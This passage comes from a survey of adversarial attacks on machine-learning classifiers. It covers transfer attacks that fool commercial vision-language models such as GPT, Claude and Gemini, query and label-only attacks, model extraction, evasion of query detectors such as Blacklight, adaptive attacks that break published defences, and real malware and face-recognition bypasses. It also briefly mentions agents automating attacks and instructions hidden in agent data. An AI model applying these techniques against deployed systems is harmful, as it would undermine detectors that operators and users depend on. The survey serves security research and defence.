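| OPS | Momentum, many transformations and random noise | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

The averages in the table leave out the surrogate and the defended models. The benchmark's own averages include the surrogate, which overstates how well every attack transfers.

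The attacker can also attack an ensemble of several surrogates at once, so that the change has to work on all of them. Four of the targets, including ViT, are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and work quite differently from ResNet-50. The momentum attack fooled these four on 22.8% of images on average when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. Adding three more surrogates, none of them a transformer, raised this to 54.4%.

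Targeted transfer is much harder. A standard targeted attack with 300 steps reached the chosen category on an average of 14.6% of images across the seven unseen networks, and the best attack reached it on 77.6%. Against a hardened network, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of images, and every other targeted attack succeeded on 0.3% or fewer.

### Why hardened surrogates transfer better

A hardened network is a better surrogate than an ordinary one. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained ordinary and hardened versions of four small network designs and used them to attack sixteen larger networks, half of them hardened. The scores below are the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs altered within a budget of 16/255, so a lower score means better transfer.

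| Surrogate | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that hardening makes networks learn similar robust features and so share a weakness. An attack developed on an ordinary surrogate can exploit many fragile patterns, including some that no other network uses. A hardened surrogate doesn't rely on most of these patterns, so the attack has to change something that other networks also use. This fits the results, in which a hardened surrogate helped most against hardened targets (35 percentage points) and only modestly against ordinary ones (6 points). It also means a company that publishes a hardened model gives attackers a better surrogate.

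### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words, so they have no fixed list of categories to attack. Attackers target the image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They pick a source image, such as a pizza, and a target image, such as an elephant, then alter the pizza image until its embedding is close to the elephant's. Commercial models' encoders are secret, so attackers use public ones such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on public ones, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), so researchers usually add ensembles and input transformations.

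In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved an earlier attack that matched random crops of the two images. They found that the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost unrelated. The encoders divide each crop into patches on a fixed grid, so even a small shift changes what every patch contains. They therefore averaged the gradients of ten crops at each step, which kept what the gradients had in common and cancelled much of the rest.

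The attack used four CLIP encoders as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. On 100 pairs of images, it succeeded on 60% of pairs against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more surrogates raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three models attacked, also judged whether the answers matched the target image. On a stricter test, which required all the human-chosen keywords to match, the four-encoder attack scored 20%, 16% and 48%. The models often named roughly the right subject without fully describing the target image. At a budget of 4/255, every transfer attack Zhao and colleagues tried was weak against the two OpenAI models.

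Reasoning about the image gave little protection. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images. Its output sometimes mentioned odd visual artefacts and then described the target image anyway.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates and the same budget on 1,000 pairs, and asked each model for a description of at most 25 words. Their attack averaged 75.0% across six commercial models. On five newer ones, tested in August 2026, it averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, varying the brightness and colour balance during the attack raised the average from 67.5% to 85.5%. Compressing the images as JPEGs before giving them to the models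 lowered that average only to 80.3%. The best of six such defences, a learned filter called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

Altered images can also fool models after an ordinary upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models, used through their normal browser pages, describing an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

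### Queries that return scores

If the target returns a score for every category, the attacker can measure the slopes instead of computing them. They raise one colour value by a small amount $h$ and query the model, then lower it by $h$ and query again:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full gradient costs about 301,000 queries, and an attack like PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

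A cheaper method is to change all the values at once in a random direction $u$. Two queries give the slope along $u$, and the attacker averages over $q$ such directions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)}{2h} \, u_j.$$

With 50 directions, each step takes 100 queries. The estimate is crude, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of only about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But each direction gets a positive weight if the loss rises along it and a negative weight if the loss falls, so the estimate points at least slightly uphill as long as the loss is nearly linear over the distance $h$. Many small steps therefore still raise the loss.

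The attacker can also use fewer queries by changing blocks of pixels together. If each block of 7 by 7 pixels is treated as a unit, the image has 3,072 values to change instead of 150,528, and estimating the full gradient takes 6,144 queries.

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, does not use slopes. It picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel there up or down by the full budget, and queries the model once. It keeps the change if the correct category's lead shrinks and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack progresses. In an experiment in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), Square Attack fooled the target on every image, using an average of 2,317 queries.

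### Queries that return only a label

When the model returns only a label, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the border between inputs the model puts in different categories. In a label-only attack, the attacker therefore starts on the far side of the boundary, with an image the model already misclassifies, and tries to bring it closer to the original.

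Boundary Attack works by trial and error. To get the model to classify a picture of a robin as a toaster, the attacker might start from a photograph of a toaster. At each step they make a small random change that keeps the image about as far from the robin picture as before, then a small change that brings it closer. If the model still classifies the image as a toaster, they keep the result. After many steps the image looks like a robin but is still just on the toaster side of the model's decision boundary.

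HopSkipJump uses its queries more efficiently. It first finds where the line between the two images crosses the boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the crossing. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then tries a batch of small random changes around that point and averages them, weighting each by +1 if the model still gives the wrong answer and −1 if it gives the right one. The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the wrong category. The attack steps in that direction, searches back towards the original image for a closer crossing, and repeats.

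Both attacks start from a misclassified image, so their success rate is always 100% unless the test also limits the size of the change. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, gave HopSkipJump about 500 queries per image against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It succeeded every time, but the average L-infinity change was 0.361, or 92 of the 255 steps in a colour value, which anyone would notice. Keeping the change within the usual limit takes far more queries. In a targeted test by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only method succeeded 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score succeeded almost every time.

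### Copying the target

An attacker can also query the target many times and train a copy of it on the answers, a method called model extraction. The copy is a surrogate that resembles the target much more closely than a downloaded model does, and the attacker can compute its gradients without further queries.

Copying a whole model can take a lot of queries. DisGUIDE, a method that needs no data of its own, uses at least four million to copy a CIFAR-10 model. But the attacker only has to make the copy once, and can then use it for any number of attacks. Suya and colleagues also argue that the copy doesn't need to be faithful, because it only has to share the target's weaknesses.

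Existing surrogates can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, even without copying the target model. One paper reported that ODS-RGF, a query attack guided by four surrogates, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which used no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues later used the same four surrogates to try an ordinary transfer attack first, then ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed. This combination fooled the target on every image with an average of 117 queries.

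Chistyakova and Pautov's method, Contract and Conquer, copies the target's behaviour only near one image. The attacker takes 10,000 photographs, picks the 299 closest to the image under attack, and uses the target to label them. They train a small network on these and the image itself, then run a white-box attack on that network. If the result also fools the target, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker adds the failed example to the training data with the target's label, trains the copy again, and restricts the next search to a smaller region around the failed example.

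They prove that under certain assumptions this must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the copy classifies all its training examples correctly with some margin $m$, which is half the gap between its top two scores, and that its scores never change faster than a rate $G$. Let $r$ be the radius of the first search and $t$, a number below 1, the factor by which each region shrinks. After $k$ failures, the next adversarial example must lie within $t^k r$ of the last one, so the copy's scores can differ between the two by at most $G t^k r$. Once

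$$G \, t^k r \le m,$$

the copy cannot give a different answer anywhere in the region. But the proof assumes that the white-box attack always fools the copy, so one of the earlier examples must already have fooled the target. With $t = 0.99$ and $r = 0.125$, as in the experiments, and made-up values of $G = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, this takes at most 252 rounds.

The proof doesn't show that every model can be fooled, because it assumes that attacks on the copy keep succeeding. If the target has no adversarial examples in the region, those attacks must eventually fail. An attacker can at least check each round whether the assumptions still hold.

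In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, with labels only and a limit of 500 queries, the method succeeded on every image. The average L-infinity change was 0.153 for ResNet-50 and 0.165 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.361 and 0.563 for HopSkipJump. Both of the method's averages exceed the stated search radius of 0.125, so the runs do not exactly match the conditions of the proof. A change of 0.153 is also almost five times the usual limit of 8/255. The method saves queries, but most of these adversarial examples would count as failures under that limit.

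### Query limits and detection

A service can limit how many queries each customer makes, charge for them, or return labels without scores. These measures work best against attacks that need thousands of queries per image. They do less against the hybrid attack, which needs 117 on average, and nothing against pure transfer, which sends the target only the finished image. Limits are also hard to enforce when the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, because the attacker can query it as often as they like, even though the enclave hides the weights.

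Another defence is to look for attacks in progress. Attackers who rely on queries send long runs of nearly identical images, which few honest customers do. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and raises an alarm when too many are alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several versions, including one that compares the queries from each account and another, Blacklight, that reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and looks for matches. Both can raise false alarms on harmless series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Boundary detection looks instead for queries on which the model's top two scores are almost equal, since many of the queries in a label-only attack are near the boundary, but by then the attacker may be close to a working adversarial example.

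An attacker who knows about the detector can adapt to it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that adds enough randomness to its queries to stop their fingerprints from matching, and Blacklight detected none of its runs. Blacklight had been a strong defence against attacks that ignored it, so a detection rate measured only on standard attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector would do against an attacker who adapts.

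### How black-box tests mislead

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. When Suya and colleagues instead gave eleven targeted attacks 30 minutes per batch of images, the success rate of one, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another attack, SMI-FGSM, after 100 steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and succeeded more often when both had the same amount of time.

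Running an attack for more steps does not always help, and the attacker cannot easily tell when to stop. Success on the surrogate does not show when, because attacks fool it on every image almost immediately, long before success on the target levels off. Against one hardened network, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, although the loss on the surrogate kept rising. A paper that reports the best step for each attack therefore uses information that a real attacker without query access would not have.

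Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. With a generous budget and ordinary networks, nearly all the attacks had success rates close to 100%. Halving the budget to 8/255 lowered some rates below 60%, and against a hardened network the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did no better than an older one, VMI-FGSM, when tested under the same conditions. They also warn that many papers test images at a higher precision than normal image files can store. Saving an image as a PNG or JPEG rounds its values, which can undo part of a small change.

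The choice of images also affects the results. In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) found that photographs are easier to attack when the main object is small or has little texture. In tests on commercial models, the attack of Jia and colleagues averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs of images but 75.0% on 1,000, against the same six models. Two rival attacks also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier.

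In most transfer tests, the surrogate and the target learned from the same collection of images, or from very similar ones. This is the most common assumption that makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. Someone attacking a private medical classifier would more likely have plenty of loosely related pictures from the internet and none from the hospital. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's.

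## How much is knowledge of the model worth to an attacker?

"White-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about the model itself. The attacker may also know which data the model learned from, how it was trained, and what defences protect it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat knowledge of the model, data, training and defence separately, so one can ask what each adds.

### Ordering what the attacker knows

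Within each kind, Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one piece of information above another if an attacker who has the first could work out the second. Weights rank above scores because anyone with the weights can run the model and read off its scores. Scores rank above labels because the label is the category with the highest score. Some pieces can't be ranked against each other, such as query access to the scores and the network's design, because an attacker with only one of them couldn't work out the other.

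The attacker's data might be the target's own training set, other data from the same source, or unrelated data. An attacker with two of these ranks above one with either of them alone. The attacker may know anything from a single fact about the training, such as the loss function, to the complete training program. The attacker may also know the defence method and its settings, only the method, or only a list of methods the model's maker might be using.

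Many "black-box" attackers know a lot about their target. When Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened networks against transfer attacks, the attacker lacked the target's weights but had its training data and training program.

### What the weights add on ImageNet

Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on attacks, all from 2022 or later, and compared the results that some of them reported for undefended ImageNet classifiers.

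| What the attacker has | Attacks | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, sometimes with data | SSAH, LGV, BIA, ATA | 95.6%, 97.1%, 97.8%, 100% |
| Queries that return scores | Pixle | 98.5% |
| Queries that return labels | MASSA | 99.5% |
| Training data, training program and a list of likely designs | LGV, ATA, BIA | 72.4%, 79.7%, 93.5% |
| The same, plus more data from the same source | SSAH | 19.1% |

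Attacks that used only queries brought accuracy close to zero, and most of the transfer attacks also did well. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than researchers had thought, because knowing the data and training can make up for not having the weights.

The comparison is rough because every row combines results from different papers. BIA could change each colour value by up to 10/256, ATA could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and MASSA limited the L2 norm of the change. These different limits probably explain why the attack that used only labels did slightly better than the one that used scores, even though labels carry less information. The targets also differed, and LGV's transfer attack caused 89.6% error on one network but 45.4% on another.

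The error rates also include the roughly 25% of ImageNet photographs that the networks misclassify without any attack. If LGV's transfer attack corrected none of those mistakes, its 72.4% error rate means it fooled the networks on about 63% of the photographs they had classified correctly. SSAH's 19.1% is lower than the usual error rate without an attack, so SSAH probably counts errors differently.

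Comparing each method with and without access to the weights gives a somewhat fairer estimate. Access raised the error rate by 4 percentage points for BIA, 20 for ATA and 25 for LGV, although the targets still differed for at least ATA and LGV. None of the transfer attacks was tested on a defended ImageNet model, so these figures apply only to undefended classifiers.

### Deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, avoided most of these problems by running every attack themselves with the same budget, 9/255. A deepfake is an image or video in which AI has altered or generated a person's face, and a detector sorts images into real and fake. They trained five detectors (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) on FaceForensics++, a collection whose fakes were made by four methods. They attacked images from that collection and from Celeb-DF, whose fakes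 were made by a different face-swapping method. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency patterns because some detectors look for traces of forgery there.

| Surrogate's design | Attacked images | Success of PGD | Success of FGSM | Success of FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different | FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
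| Same as the target's | Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different | Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On FaceForensics++ images, using a surrogate whose design differed from the target detector's lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points for PGD, 15 for FGSM and 26 for FPBA. PGD still fooled the target nine times out of ten without access to it.

The drop on Celeb-DF is harder to interpret. Serrano and colleagues trained all the surrogates on FaceForensics++, the same collection as the targets, and took only the attacked images from Celeb-DF. Although they present this as the case in which attacker and defender have different data, the 65.1% shows how well the attack works on unfamiliar images, not what an attacker would lose without the training data. Part of it may not be due to the attack, since the detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF even before the attack.

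### Why an earlier study found weaker transfer

The method comes from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), which did give attackers different training data. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance, the share of training examples in each category. Attacker and target can match or differ on each, which makes eight cases. Alecci and colleagues collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 networks, one for each combination of two sources, three architectures and four class balances, and used every network to attack every other.

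Attacks transferred much less well than in the deepfake study. When the attacker's model and the target had different designs, most attacks almost always failed, even though the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.3, more than eight times the limit in the deepfake study. Simple edits that use no model, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, beat the computed attacks in roughly a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the designs differed.

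Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Networks that told bikes from motorbikes were almost never wrong, and attacks transferred poorly between them. Attacks transferred much better between networks that told men from women, which made more mistakes. Deepfake detectors depend on faint traces of forgery, which a small change can easily cover up. An attacker seems to need less knowledge of the model when the task is already hard for the classifier.

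Class balance also mattered. When 20% of the training pictures showed men and 80% showed women, it was easy to make the network mistake a man for a woman and very hard to do the reverse. Malware and hate speech are often the rarer category in a detector's training data, so the mistake attackers want, classifying them as harmless, may also be the easier one to cause.

### What knowing the defence adds

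None of the 83 papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected used knowledge of a defence. Serrano and colleagues tested adversarial training, the usual way to make a network harder to fool. They retrained the detectors on sets in which 20% of the images were adversarial examples, created using either the detector's own design or all five designs. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks.

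| Adversarial examples in training | Same design, FaceForensics++ | Different design, FaceForensics++ | Same design, Celeb-DF | Different design, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, own design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA, all designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, all designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

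On FaceForensics++ images, adversarial training helped a lot, especially with varied examples. On Celeb-DF images, it often made the detectors easier to fool, most clearly when the training used FGSM. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the traces left by the attacks used in training. A developer would not have noticed this from ordinary testing, because the retrained detectors did slightly better than the originals on unaltered Celeb-DF images.

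Even the good results come from tests against an attacker who ignores the defence. Serrano and colleagues made all the adversarial examples on the original detectors, before the retraining. PGD almost never fooled detectors retrained on PGD examples, but FGSM fooled them 7% to 43% of the time, depending on the detector. An attacker who knew about the retraining could switch to FGSM or, with the retrained detector's weights, compute new examples against it.

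Both of these would be adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation was an early example, and the fault it exposed, gradient masking, turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to attackers who have the weights. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits set in the papers that proposed them.

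Some of the seven process the image in a way that has no usable slope, such as compressing it as a JPEG. If the processing step is $g$ and the classifier is $f$, the attacker can exploit the fact that $g(x)$ looks almost the same as $x$. They apply $g$ as normal when running the model, but leave it out when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x) \big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. This method lowered it to 9%.

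Other defences add randomness, for example by randomly resizing and padding each image. A gradient computed for one random version may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many versions. This reduced the resizing defence's accuracy to zero, although its designers had reported 32.8% under their strongest attack and called an attack on a wider range of random versions "computationally impossible".

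Masking can also interfere with adversarial training. The designers of thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

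Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking that a tester can check for. A defense is suspect if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if an attack that can change images without limit still fails on some of them.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with a test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack written for another defence.

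One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any single point is misleading. For each step of the attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slopes at 20,000 random points around the image. Accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

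Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and measuring how the logits changed. PGD examples stood out because PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph from another category and altered the input until its logits matched the photograph's, averaging over the noise. The detector, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, caught none of these examples.

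The original tests of these defences had also assumed that the attacker had the weights. The later attacks did better because they were tailored to the defence, so the fall from 50.0% to 0.16% is a fair measure of how much understanding a defence can help an attacker. That fall is far larger than the 4 to 25 points that having the weights added on ImageNet, although the two figures come from very different tests.

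### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one needs careful tuning to its defence. If that were still true, the shortage of experts would protect many classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model agents could do the work. Each agent received the paper and code for an image defence and had to produce images that defeated it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course.

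The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. The newer Claude Opus 4 broke about as many course defences as Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79% against 75%), but more than twice as many real ones (30% against 13%). Carlini and colleagues explain that the course defences are also published methods, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in working with messy research code than in understanding the defence. Agents did not do much better when given the published paper that had already broken a defence. Some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified, so breaking one doesn't always mean that the original defence is broken.

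Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. Two more recent papers study attacks on language models rather than image classifiers. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an agent invent new white-box attack algorithms, which outperformed more than thirty existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data. It reports that automatically adapted attacks defeated most of them, though some defences built into the surrounding system held up. Although neither result is about image classifiers, it would now be unwise to rely on adaptive attacks needing a human expert.

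### Is secrecy a defence?

Secrecy offers some protection, depending on what the maker hides and whether the attacker can query the model. If anyone can send unlimited queries to an undefended classifier, hiding its weights does little to protect it. Hiding them helps more if the attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from another model, particularly when the design is also secret and the classifier is very good at its task.

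An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one will. A spammer can easily make ten attempts, so keeping the model secret helps less against spammers than against someone who has to get a forged picture past a detector on the first try.

Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test of a defence should assume that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can query the model. Designs are hard to keep secret because attackers can often guess them. Alecci and colleagues point out that attacker and target may end up with matching models because both chose the best one available. Weights, training data and the random choices a defence makes as it runs are easier to hide. One of the broken defences rebuilds an image out of patches from clean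 pictures, and it may work better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds the image.

Hiding the defence is riskier because it also keeps outsiders from finding its faults. Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code of all thirteen defences to find their weaknesses. If those defences had been secret, their makers might have kept trusting them until an attacker found the same weaknesses.

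Publishing a model's weights removes most of these protections. Attackers can compute gradients and run as many queries as they like on their own computers, where the maker can't limit or detect them. The maker also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Open weights can also help an attacker target private classifiers built on them. A company might take a published model, train it further on its own data and keep the result secret. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer works best when the surrogate is very close to the target, and that sharing a design isn't enough, because networks that start from different random weights can differ considerably inside. The company's private model is likely to be closer to the published model than to a network trained from scratch, so the published model is a good surrogate, at least until further training or updates make the two less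 alike.

How much a maker loses by publishing a model's weights depends on where the model's robustness came from. The hardened CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of images correctly when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with full access to the weights. That attack already used the weights, so publishing them would not reduce the 47%. A classifier that has faced only transfer attacks, which are built on a different model, could lose nearly all its apparent robustness if its weights were published.

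## Which attacks work against classifiers in real use?

Most of the experiments so far counted an attack as a success if the model gave a wrong answer. A real attacker wants something more, such as a stolen password or a paid benefit claim. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists three ways in which laboratory attacks differ from real ones. Researchers usually attack a model on its own, while a real attacker must get past the whole system around it. Researchers often assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, which real attackers rarely do. Researchers also keep their changes to the input too small to notice, which many real attackers don't need to do. The first two differences make real attacks harder, but the third makes them easier.

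### Keeping the altered object working

An image is still a valid image after an attacker changes its pixels, but an attacker who changes a malicious program has to keep it working. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that asks the operating system to write a file. Changing that request to "read a file" changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte may crash it. The request also can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel value can, so the small steps of FGSM and PGD have no direct equivalent.

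Many detectors first turn a file into a list of features, such as the requests it makes. An attacker who computes the best change to that list may get a list that no working program could produce. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of phishing detectors, warns that some published attacks may make this mistake.

On the other hand, nobody looks at the bytes of a program. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that malware with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to the attacker as malware with ten, as long as it still works. A perturbation budget is therefore a poor measure of what limits a malware author, which in practice is how many bytes can change without breaking the file.

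### Road signs and other physical objects

A sticker on a road sign has to work from many angles and in different light, and Guo and colleagues add that it has to survive printing. A change of 8/255 per colour value would probably be lost, because a passing cloud can change the sign's brightness by far more. Physical attacks therefore tend to use large, visible changes, such as printed patches, patterned spectacle frames or textures that cover a whole object.

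A moving car's camera also photographs the same sign many times. Suppose it takes 30 pictures on the approach, and the car stops if the classifier recognises a stop sign in at least five of them. A sticker that works in 80% of the pictures leaves six in which the classifier recognises the sign, so the car still stops. The sticker would have to work in at least 26 pictures to keep the car from stopping. A success rate measured on single photographs can therefore overstate the danger to a system that combines pictures.

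It is also unclear who would carry out such an attack. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that image recognition has few real adversaries, with exceptions such as terrorists who tamper with self-driving cars, whereas malware authors must evade detection to earn anything. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply remove it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly objects that many academic demonstrations prove an attack is possible without identifying anyone who would want to use it.

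### Face recognition

Fooling face recognition can pay well, because banks and government offices use it to check identity. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes several cases. It labels each one as either an incident or an exercise, which is usually a demonstration by researchers.

In a 2020 exercise, MITRE's own testers demonstrated a physical attack on a commercial face-identification service, designed to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another exercise in 2024, testers at iProov, a company that sells identity checks, defeated a face check on mobile phones by feeding it face-swapped images in place of the camera's images. The check included liveness tests, which are meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Replacing the camera's images also avoids problems with lighting, angle and printing.

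Criminals have used the same idea. In a scheme that began in 2018, two people hijacked the camera feed of a face check at a Shanghai tax office and collected $77 million through false invoices. By 2024, criminals could buy ProKYC, a tool that produces fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos for opening accounts.

In another fraud, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in a wig, then wore the same wig for the selfie that the identity check required. The software correctly matched his face in the two pictures. The system failed because it accepted the forged licence, so a more robust face classifier would not have stopped him.

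### Malware

Nasr and colleagues studied a case in which computing gradients did help. Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment. After a quick check for known malware, a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. The researchers, most of them at Google, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

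Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so this was a white-box attack. A byte can't change by a fraction, so the attack used the gradient only to find the bytes that most affected the model's output. It then tried replacement values for those bytes, kept the one that worked best, and repeated. The researchers changed only parts that don't affect what a file does, such as comments.

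| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success against Magika |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| The weights, keeping the file format intact | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate, trained in the same way from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates, against the defended version | 50 | 20% |

When the files had to stay valid, the attack needed 13 bytes instead of five, which made it only slightly harder. In a full test, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They had to fool Magika and also get past separate rule-based checks, and the changes they made to pass those checks could leave some recipients unable or unwilling to open the file.

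Using a private model with different weights helped only until the attacker trained several surrogate models. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. The researchers instead scrambled each block of 16 bytes with a secret key before passing it to the model, using one round of a standard encryption method. The model could still learn to recognise file types, but an attacker without the key couldn't predict how changing a byte would alter the model's input. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key and weights, and changing a large number of bytes at random can still cause errors.

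A well-known attack on a commercial malware detector was much simpler. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus product relied too heavily on certain strings of text, including some from a particular game. Adding those strings to the end of a malicious file did not affect how the program ran but made it look harmless, much as the word "thesis" did for the spam email. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the method worked 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even at that rate, an unskilled attacker could have used it. Cylance patched the product within days, but the CERT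 Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features in similar ways.

MITRE records two other demonstrations that resemble the black-box and grey-box attacks described earlier. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. In 2021, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's malware detectors, knowing its features but not its weights, and most of their altered files evaded it.

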